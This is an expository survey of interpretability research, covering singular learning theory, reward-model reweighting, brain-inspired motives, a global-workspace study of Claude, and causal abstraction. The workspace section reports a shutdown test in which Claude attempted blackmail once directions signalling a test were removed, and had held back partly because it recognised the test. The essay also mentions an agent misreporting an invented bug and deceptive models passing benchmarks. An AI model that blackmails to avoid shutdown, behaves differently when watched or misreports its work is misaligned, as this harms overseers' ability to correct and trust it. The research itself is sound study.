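### Thousands of programs with the same behaviour

Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, using programs whose workings they knew completely. The programs were finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. Each machine received a string of either As and Bs or 0s and 1s, and had to accept it if it contained an A or a 0. It had a starting state, two intermediate states, an accepting state and a rejecting state.

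There are about 30.5 billion ways to choose the rules of such a machine. Nearly 19 million of these give the right answer for all 28 strings of up to three symbols. Many of them differ only in rules that no test string uses. Once the researchers had set those rules to a standard value, 38,019 machines remained. Like Benson-Tilsen's two hash tables, they give identical answers on every test but work differently inside.

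An automaton has no loss landscape of its own, because each rule is either in force or not. Snikkers and colleagues therefore replaced each rule, which sends the machine to one state, with a set of probabilities for all five states, so that a slightly faulty machine has a slightly higher loss. This let them calculate the susceptibility of each of the 15 rules to each of the 28 strings.

Some of the machines keep accepted and rejected strings apart. In one of them, only accepted strings ever reach the first intermediate state and only rejected strings reach the second. Other machines send both kinds of string through the same state. Snikkers and colleagues call the first sort path-separable, and they proved that this property leaves a trace in the table of susceptibilities. If no accepted string visits the second intermediate state, faults in that state's rules can't affect the answer for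 an accepted string. For such a string $x$ and rule $C$, the susceptibility reduces to

$$\chi_{x}^{C} = a_C\, b_x + c_C,$$

where $a_C$ and $c_C$ depend only on the rule and $b_x$ depends only on the string. Every column in this part of the table is therefore a mixture of the same two columns, which means that its rank is at most 2. The same holds for rejected strings and the rules of the first intermediate state.

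All the path-separable machines passed this test, as the theorem requires. More surprisingly, all the other machines failed it. However their states were divided, at least one of the two parts of the table had a rank above 2. There were no exceptions among the 38,019 machines, but nobody has proved that this holds for other tasks. Sampling noise can raise the rank of a table, but it probably didn't here, because the extra patterns were large, with the third-largest typically about half the size of the largest.

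The other theorem concerns symmetry. Some machines have rules that stay the same when A is swapped with 0 and B with 1. Snikkers and colleagues proved that swapping the corresponding rows and columns of such a machine's susceptibility table also leaves the table unchanged. They scored the estimated tables from 0 for perfect symmetry to 1 for none. The median score was 0.015 for machines with the symmetry and 0.183 for machines without it.

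These results are the best evidence that geometry reflects the structure of a program. Tests of behaviour on the 28 strings could not have told any of these machines apart, but the susceptibilities sorted them by how they reach their answers. A critic could say that the concepts came first again, because the researchers had defined path separation and symmetry before they looked. But the machines also formed smaller clusters that neither theorem explains. By trial and error, the researchers found that these clusters matched particular rules, such as whether a machine stays in its starting state when it reads a B or a 1. They noticed a distinction in the geometry before anyone had a name for it, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that measurements can help with this step. This distinction was easy to name, though, because the researchers could look up every rule.

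The setting also avoids most of the difficulties of a real network. These machines were not trained, so the results don't show whether gradient descent favours some of them. Each machine solves its task perfectly, and each column of the table belongs to a rule with a clear purpose. In a language model, researchers have to choose which groups of weights to treat as components, and a poor choice might hide the structure.

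### Brackets in a language model

Ji and colleagues looked for the same connection in Pythia-1B, a public language model with a billion parameters whose developers released 154 snapshots from its training. The model has 144 components, of which 128 are attention heads and 16 are blocks that process each token separately. The task was to close nested brackets correctly, for example by following "( [ ]" with ")". The finished model was right about 60% of the time. In most of its errors, it opened another bracket, which is legal but which the test didn't count as correct.

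They first found a circuit by ordinary methods, without looking at the geometry. Its 26 components encode the brackets, track the open ones, determine which type must close next, select the matching bracket and shape the final prediction. To test the tracking components, they deleted the directions that seemed to store the open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas deleting random directions hardly changed it.

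They then measured the geometry around each component at every snapshot, mainly through average curvature, which is how quickly the model's predictions change after a small nudge to the component's weights in a random direction. If geometry reflects the circuit, a component's curvature should change when its importance to the task, as measured by ablation, changes. Between neighbouring snapshots, changes in curvature and changes in importance had a median correlation of 0.51.

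Much of this correlation comes from a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the typical ablation effect of all 144 components instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50. With the ablation effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. So curvature mostly indicates when the model as a whole is changing, and adds only a little information about which part is responsible. For 82% of the components, curvature matched their own ablation effect at least somewhat better than expected from these comparisons.

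Another measure, closer to the idea behind $\lambda$, counts how many directions the data constrain. It was more specific, with a correlation of 0.40 with a component's own changes and 0.13 with the typical ones. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components of the circuit, which are the ones researchers most want to find. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrained, so their effect grew while the count stayed the same.

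At the end of training, ranking the components by their estimated learning coefficients gave similar results to ranking them by ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. The lower figure is harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues hadn't identified a circuit for natural text, but it gives little reason to expect the method to work on ordinary language yet.

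### What the samplers measure

In the same study, Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem with estimates of $\lambda$ and susceptibilities. These estimates require sampling weights at which the network still behaves the same way. In Pythia-1B, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the sampler close enough to the trained weights to prevent this, the samples no longer depended on the loss. Many earlier estimates for large models may therefore describe a wider region of weights, including some at which the network behaves differently.

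They avoided the problem by checking each sample and staying where the predictions hardly changed. In that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the first correction beyond it made up only about 0.03% at a typical setting. The models $u^4$ and $u^2v^2$ show why singular learning theory can matter in principle, and Snikkers and colleagues give a tiny automaton in which susceptibilities detect a kind of error that the curvature misses entirely, but such effects barely appeared in Pythia-1B.

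The count of constrained directions in Pythia-1B also did not settle on a value. Measuring a hundred times more finely increased it roughly fifteenfold, because the model has directions of every degree of steepness and no clear gap between those that matter and those that don't. In the four small models, $\lambda$ is a fixed exponent that we reach by shrinking $\varepsilon$. The Pythia-1B count can still be useful for comparing components at one scale, but it is not the constant that the theory describes.

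One result favours the wider samples. During training, Pythia-1B gradually learned to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was. The standard sampler's estimate changed along with this ability (correlation 0.46), but none of the careful local measures did. The standard sampler therefore seems to detect something real, although the theory doesn't explain what.

### Changing what a reward model prefers

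The largest practical test concerns something closer to values, the preferences of reward models. Developers often train a chat model with the help of a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. If the reward model has bad preferences, the chat model learns to satisfy them. One common fault is favoring long, heavily formatted answers. In public datasets of such choices, people preferred the longer answer only 56% to 63% of the time, but reward models exaggerate this preference.

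In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove the fault from a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They used a benchmark that presents the same right and wrong answers in several styles. The right answer is longer or more elaborate than the wrong one in the easy comparisons, and shorter or plainer in the hard ones. The original model got 87.6% of the easy comparisons right and 42.4% of the hard ones, so style clearly influenced its scores.

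The researchers calculated how the losses on the easy, neutral and hard comparisons would respond to each of 74,508 training pairs. They then ran the calculation in reverse. They specified the change they wanted, a higher loss on the easy comparisons and a lower one on the rest, and solved for new weights on the training pairs:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j.$$

Here $d\mu$ is the desired change, $\chi^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of the table of susceptibilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A pair with weight 1.5 counts 1.5 times as much as before. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those pairs. They then retrained the reward model from the same starting point.

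The new model got 56.6% of the hard comparisons right, a gain of 14.2 percentage points, so it relied less on style. But it did worse on the easy ones, at 73.6%, and its overall accuracy stayed about the same. Its accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for conversation but hardly changed for computer code.

As a side effect, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy comparisons that test whether the model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which people had preferred a much longer answer to a short refusal, since discouraging length would also discourage the model from learning that preference. They found 2,112 such pairs, with an average weight of only 0.27. When they set these weights back to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on the hard comparisons remained. A developer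 could use this kind of diagnosis to trace a fault in behaviour to the specific data that cause it.

The weights also raised accuracy on the hard comparisons in other models, without any new measurements. The gain was 16.0 points in a smaller model from the same family and 13.6 in a larger one, but only 2.8 in a model with a different architecture. This is a partial success on the test of whether a description carries over to other systems.

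It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to singular learning theory. Susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions, an older way to estimate how a training example affects a model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a form of influence-based data selection. They also made changes far too large for the formula to guarantee the result, and had to find a suitable strength by trial and error. A rival method that suppresses formatting features found by sparse autoencoders achieved gains of up to 13.2 points on another reward model without retraining. The susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 hours of computation on advanced chips.

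For alignment, the harder limitation is that the researchers used a benchmark to specify what they wanted. They could do this because it is easy to make a wrong answer longer. Removing a hidden goal this way would require test questions on which a model with that goal does measurably worse than a model without it, and a deceptive model might do equally well on all of them.

### From automata to goals

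Singular learning theory would be more useful if researchers could recognise a dangerous structure from the geometry before it affected any test results, but none of these experiments shows that they can. The automata would allow a simple test, because machines that agree on all strings of up to three symbols can disagree on longer ones. Researchers could check whether susceptibilities calculated only from the short strings predict which machines will fail on the long ones. Snikkers and colleagues didn't test this, so the link from structure to generalisation, where Skalse's criticism applies, is still the weakest in the argument.

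Garrett Baker hopes to reach a theory of values by crossing a single layer, but the success with automata depended on knowing exactly what to look for. Path separation has a precise definition in terms of the states a machine visits, which let the researchers prove how it affects the geometry. Nobody has a comparable definition of what it is for a network to want something. Without one, a researcher could have an accurate table of susceptibilities for a model with a dangerous goal and still not know which part of the table to check.

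## The case for learning from the brain

People certainly want things, so the brain is a natural place to look for an account of what wanting is. AI safety researchers use neuroscience in three different ways, and the objection about levels of abstraction affects each differently. Byrnes looks for the origin of human motives. A group of neuroscientists has published a roadmap of projects that range from theories of the brain's goals to simulations of its cells. Some interpretability researchers take a theory of how the human mind is organised and check whether a language model is organised the same way.

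### Byrnes on learning and steering

Byrnes, a physicist by training and now a research fellow at Astera, describes his focus as "brain algorithms". In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI that he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. A part that learns from scratch starts life with nothing useful in it, like an empty memory or a neural network with random weights. Byrnes thinks this is true of more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum, which he calls the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes specify its circuits directly, and it produces innate reactions and rewards.

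When a child first eats cake, the Steering Subsystem detects sugar and sends a reward. Parts of the Learning Subsystem gradually learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do, and once the child has eaten cake a few times, these parts make the same prediction when the child just thinks of cake. The Steering Subsystem can then reward the thought, so the child starts making plans to get cake.

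This division explains why Byrnes pays little attention to individual neurons. If the cortex starts out nearly blank, most of its adult wiring records what one person happened to learn, such as the way to school. An engineer would have no reason to copy that wiring, but would need the cortex's learning rule and a list of what the Steering Subsystem rewards, and could write both as ordinary software.

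Social motives are harder to explain than a taste for sugar. Genes can make sugar rewarding because the tongue has sugar detectors, but no sense organ detects that a friend is unhappy. The concepts of that friend and of unhappiness form in the Learning Subsystem after birth. Like the keys in Benson-Tilsen's hash tables, they may end up in different places in different brains, so genes cannot wire an innate circuit to them in advance.

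Byrnes proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch* (2024). It works roughly like this:

1. The brainstem has crude innate detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces and voices.
2. The Learning Subsystem learns to predict when these detectors will respond. The prediction eventually occurs when we only think about a person.
3. Thinking about a friend's pain also weakly activates our own predictions of pain.
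4. The Steering Subsystem therefore receives a faint pain signal together with a signal that we are thinking about a person. It can have an innate response to this combination, and the response can differ for friends and enemies.

If this is right, a friend's relief can be rewarding even though no gene encodes the concept of a friend. Byrnes has since described two such rewards. "Sympathy reward" makes us care how other people feel, and "approval reward" makes it pleasant to think they admire us.

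In the long term, he hopes engineers could give an AI system similar motives by writing a suitable reward function, the code that scores what the system does. He has said he is somewhat more optimistic about this route than about other ways of controlling such a system's motives, though he thinks people should work on both. According to an automated summary posted under *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his latest revision makes reward function design a research priority and criticises the idea that interpretability alone could solve the problem. His reasons are that future systems will be very large, keep learning after their release and come from companies in a hurry.

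Benson-Tilsen exempts Byrnes from his doubts about neuroscience. In his dialogue, the speaker Red grants that neuroscience is worthwhile if researchers do it with good taste and hold on to the goal of understanding minds, and gives Byrnes as the example. Byrnes keeps to that goal in his work on social motives. He starts with a question about minds (how genes can make us care about something they cannot identify) and then uses anatomy to rule out answers, rather than searching recordings of neurons for patterns in the hope that a theory will emerge.

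The theory is still mostly untested. Psychologists who think infants are born with some knowledge of objects and people would dispute its claim about how much of the brain starts out blank. The proposed circuit could produce spite as easily as compassion, so an engineer who copied it would have to get the details right. Byrnes expects dangerous AI to learn largely from rewards, as he thinks brains do. But language models get most of their knowledge by predicting human-written text, so his account of motives may apply to them only in part.

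In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone calls Byrnes's synthesis "remarkable". Marblestone suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific goals for learning, and he co-wrote the roadmap, which includes a project to identify such goals.

### Eight projects at every level

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, assess eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. They assign most of them to Marr's levels:

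| Project | What researchers would do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what learning in the brain aims to achieve | Computational |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up existing mathematical models of human reasoning | Computational |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages modelled on evolution | Computational |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Train models to represent things as people do | Algorithmic |
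| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Build a "digital twin" of, say, a visual system and find out why it is so reliable | Algorithmic |
| Build embodied digital twins | Simulate an animal's brain and body in a virtual world | Algorithmic and implementation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and the activity of its cells | Implementation |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study AI systems with methods developed for brains | Not assigned |

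The objection about levels is strongest against detailed brain simulation. Even if a simulated person were kind, its builders might not know why. Mineault and colleagues expect such simulations to be many years away and very inefficient. They still include them in their proposals because it is hard to forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety, and researchers who studied only the higher levels might miss some. They therefore recommend working at all the levels and connecting them.

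This is reasonable advice for a funder, but it conflicts with another part of the roadmap. Humans fight wars and favour their own groups, so Mineault and colleagues want to copy only the brain's good properties, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate. To do that, researchers would have to know which details produce those properties, which the roadmap describes as hard to forecast. A complete copy would not require this knowledge, but it would reproduce the bad properties too.

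Since then, the project on sensory systems has probably advanced the most. In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. The researchers had also recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. A team that included Andreas Tolias, another co-author of the roadmap, trained a digital twin on recordings from several mice, and the twin predicted how neurons would respond to new kinds of video. These are major achievements in neuroscience, but neither study tested whether its results make an AI system safer.

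### A workspace in a language model

Researchers at Anthropic used a neuroscientific theory rather than neuroscientific data. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly run separately and unconsciously. We become conscious of something when it enters a shared "workspace" that all the processes can read from. The workspace holds little at a time. We can talk about its contents, keep them in mind and use them in unfamiliar tasks.

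Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that does the same job in Claude. They began with the ability to report, and searched for directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a matrix for each layer $\ell$:

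$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change in the activations at token $t$ affects the last layer's activations at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The researchers averaged this over a thousand pieces of text. Multiplying this average by the matrix that turns the model's last activations into word scores gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary.

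The average removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every text, while another raises it by 4 in half of the texts and lowers it by 4 in the others. Their average effects are 2 and 0, so the lens picks up only the first direction, which generally makes the model more likely to output "spider".

About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. Because of how they defined it, we should expect the J-space to affect what Claude says. More surprisingly, Claude also uses the J-space for reasoning steps it never puts into words.

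For example, Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, Claude answered "6". Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

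The researchers tested whether any direction connected with spiders would have worked. They found a direction for each hidden concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

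Global workspace theory also predicts that many processes can use the same item. One swap of "China" for "France" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps worked well for countries and badly for number words, either because Claude handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens misses the directions Claude uses for them.

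The best evidence for the theory comes from tasks the swaps did not affect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in a language the text never named, such as Spanish, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Claude evidently had the information in two forms and used only one to answer questions about the language. Someone who knew every circuit for Spanish grammar might not have thought to look for this difference, but the theory predicts it.

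Removing the ten strongest directions at every token had a similarly uneven effect. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, but Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. It also did better on mathematical problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it had less to store internally.

However, Gurnee and colleagues can't yet tell in advance which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest we could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't depend on the J-space. But then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition, whatever the experiments found. Testing the theory requires an independent way to decide which tasks are automatic, as psychologists have for people.

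Researchers already use the method in safety testing. In one test, Claude reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers removed the directions for words that suggest a test, it attempted blackmail in 13. So Claude had held back partly because it recognised the test, although it still refused in most of the altered trials, often on ethical grounds.

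The researchers also tried to change how Claude Haiku 4.5 thinks without training the behaviour itself. They interrupted unfinished tasks with a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained the model to answer by reflecting on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. The experiment is a small step towards design, and the researchers tried it because the theory suggested that a model reasons with the same things it can report.

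The method has a serious gap as a way to detect bad motives, because a harmful behaviour that training has made automatic may never involve the J-space. The lens also finds only concepts named by a single token, and it gives them as a list. If the list contained "fear" and "rain", we could not tell whether the model was worried about rain or was reading about somebody who was. This is close to the loss of meaning that Benson-Tilsen complains about. However, the idea of a workspace came from the study of human thought before researchers used it to interpret activations, which is roughly the order he recommends.

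Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, call the study a landmark but also point out differences between the human workspace and the J-space (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Loops between brain regions keep a thought active in the human workspace, but information passes through a language model's layers only once for each token. In their theory, the brain also has special neurons with long connections for the workspace, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. They consider the second difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. Researchers at Eleos AI, who contributed to the same commentary, are less sure that Claude has a global workspace and very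 uncertain whether it has experiences.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested new experiments based on tests for people. In one, Claude read a passage that hinted at France without naming it, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when it was the right answer, but made Claude about five times as likely to name France when it should have named another country. In people, the prefrontal cortex similarly holds back obvious responses. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the original findings on an open-weight model, so they are probably not limited to Claude.

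### What neuroscientists found in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists disagree about levels of abstraction. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested their field's methods on a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip powered the Apple I and, in a variant, an Atari games console. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as the chip's behaviours.

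They first disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to one or two games. Each of these helps with a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that a particular game happened to need. A neuroscientist might have concluded from the results that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors", even though the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, which the chip reads from memory.

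Their other methods also found real patterns but not how the chip works:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The transistors are physically alike and differ only in the circuits around them |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the last pixel | Some transistors with a strong preference for certain brightness levels | These transistors do not represent brightness |
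| Comparing pairs of transistors | Mostly weak correlations | The strict order in which the chip carries out instructions |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products and have no function of their own |
| Testing whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some of the real routes that information takes | What each region does with the information |
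| Reducing all the activity to a few patterns | Signals related to the clock and to reading and writing memory | How the chip decodes and executes an instruction |

Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not have helped, since they had already recorded everything. This seems to support Benson-Tilsen, whose alien computer poses almost the same problem. But the study is a harder test than interpretability researchers face, because the chip's transistors, unlike a network's trained weights, contain nothing specific to the task. Jonas and Kording also studied only three games. A researcher could probably have found the adder quickly by writing tiny programs that differed in a single instruction and comparing the chip's activity.

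In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that switching neurons off can show that a behaviour depends on them, but not what they contribute. To find that out, researchers first need to analyse the behaviour carefully so that they know what to look for. People with Parkinson's disease, for example, move slowly, which could mean that they can no longer move quickly. Behavioural experiments showed that they could make fast and accurate movements but did so less readily, as if the effort seemed less worthwhile. A neuroscientist who knew this would look for a change in how the brain weighs effort, as well as a fault in the commands to the muscles.

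Full access to a system is not enough to understand it, though defenders of interpretability often reply that neuroscience's problems come from poor access to the brain. AI researchers can record and change everything in a network, and Dehaene and colleagues call the experiment that swapped the contents of Claude's workspace "a dream for neuroscientists". But Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their chip, and neuroscience's methods still did not explain how it worked.

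Gurnee and colleagues succeeded where the chip study failed partly because they did what Krakauer and colleagues recommend. They took from psychology the distinction between reporting information and using it automatically, and designed pairs of tasks that needed the same information, one task for each purpose. They also replaced one concept with another instead of only deleting parts, so the theory had to predict a specific new answer.

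Jonas and Kording recommend that neuroscientists practise on systems whose workings they already know, and the same advice applies to interpretability researchers. Other researchers have designed neural networks with a shared workspace. If the Jacobian lens could find the workspace in a language model designed this way, we would have more reason to trust it on Claude, where nobody knows in advance what it should find.

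## Whether a network has one correct higher-level description

Much of the dispute so far has been about where to look for a good higher-level description of a network. But several descriptions might fit the same network equally well. If so, more searching would only produce more candidates, and researchers would need some other way to choose between them.

To find out whether this happens, we need a precise test of whether a description fits. Many researchers use causal abstraction. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if changing something inside the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the simple model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

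$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the simple model, $i$ is a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the simple model. The function $\tau$ translates a state of the network into a state of the simple model. On the left, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we make the matching change in the simple model and run it. The two results must be the same.

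This requires more than identical outputs, which Benson-Tilsen's two hash tables also have, and more than a successful linear probe, which can find information that the network never uses.

### Swapping a partial sum

The standard test is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from the second run into the first, and compares the new output with the simple model's prediction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$, stores the result at some location, and then adds $z$.

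The network outputs 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). The researcher also runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the activations at the chosen location, and pastes them into the first run. If that location holds $x + y$, its value changes from 3 to 9 while $z$ is still 3, so the hypothesis predicts an output of 12, which is wrong for both inputs.

If the network answers something else, the hypothesis is wrong about the algorithm or the location. If it still answers 6, the location probably plays no part in the sum. An answer of 15 suggests that the location already holds the total of all three numbers.

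But an answer of 12 does not prove the hypothesis. A network that stores $y + z$ would give 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. We can separate the two possibilities by taking the pasted activations from a different input, such as (4, 7, 9):

| What the location holds | Answer after pasting from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after pasting from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 17 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
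| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues require a full proof to show that the prediction holds for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely pass this test, so researchers usually report the share of swaps for which the network and the simple model agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call this interchange intervention accuracy in *Causal Abstraction*. The measure partly answers a complaint in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) that causal abstraction cannot grade partial explanations.

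The test can distinguish between networks trained on the same task. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to decide whether one logically complex sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model based on BERT got 88% of the hardest examples right, and a simpler network got 46%. The effects of swaps inside the BERT model partly matched a step-by-step logical procedure for the task, while those inside the simpler network did not.

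Sometimes no candidate description fits well. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied the three-number test to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. In layers 5 to 11, the hypotheses $x + y$, $y + z$ and $x + z$ each had intermediate accuracy. The network seemed to move gradually towards the total instead of finishing one step before starting the next. The two steps a person would use to describe the sum, and their order, may not correspond to anything definite in this model.

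### Every explanation of a tiny network

The opposite problem, too many good explanations, is easiest to study in networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations using both of the approaches that interpretability researchers use.

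They first looked for circuits by testing every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 that gave the right answers with everything else removed. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total.

One neuron can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) or (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the neuron computes "or". If only activations above 1.5 count, it computes "and". The second reading requires a different account of the next layer, but may still lead to a correct account of the output.

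The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searching the network for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce them further.

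These numbers probably overstate the problem for large models. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so the network's behaviour can rule out few wrong explanations. The circuits also had to pass only a lenient test. Many would probably have failed Bushnaq and colleagues' search for the most damaging combination of parts to remove or restore. The totals also include both explanations that propose different algorithms and explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons. The second kind of difference matters less to someone who wants to know what the network is doing.

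Méloux and colleagues agree that large language models may be different, but they want to see this demonstrated. They also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Evidence from real language models is more mixed. Earlier work had found small sets of neurons that handle the middle step in questions like the one about Dallas and Austin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests whether separate parts of such a set can each handle that step alone. Such alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is encouraging for explaining confident answers, but safety researchers also care about borderline cases, such as a request that a model only just refuses.

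### Matching any algorithm to any network

Philosophers encountered a more extreme version of this problem much earlier. On one early account, a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that each step matches. But if we can choose any mapping, we can label the successive states of a rock as the steps of almost any program. Geiger and colleagues recall that such "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that an account of computation needs stricter rules.

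Causal abstraction is stricter because it also requires interventions to match, but it may still not identify one correct description if researchers can use any reversible mapping, however complicated, to translate activations into an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs it.

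The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that each layer's activations preserve all the information about the input. A complicated enough mapping can therefore recover the input and calculate any variable the algorithm needs, even if the network never calculates it. The second is that, for any output, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it. After a swap, the mapping can calculate the answer the algorithm predicts and choose activations that lead to it. The network's output then matches the algorithm's prediction after every swap, but only because the mapping has performed the algorithm itself.

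The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has enough neurons to pair with the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it solves the task. These are reasonable for most language models, although real models may satisfy the two main assumptions only approximately.

The researchers then showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Changing this variable should change the answer to "Kristi".

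They tested this on language models from the Pythia family. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights. An untrained model cannot do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the algorithm. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training.

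Linear mappings, which only rotate or reflect the activations, gave much more informative results. Their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only when training was finished. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear mapping can also learn some of the task.

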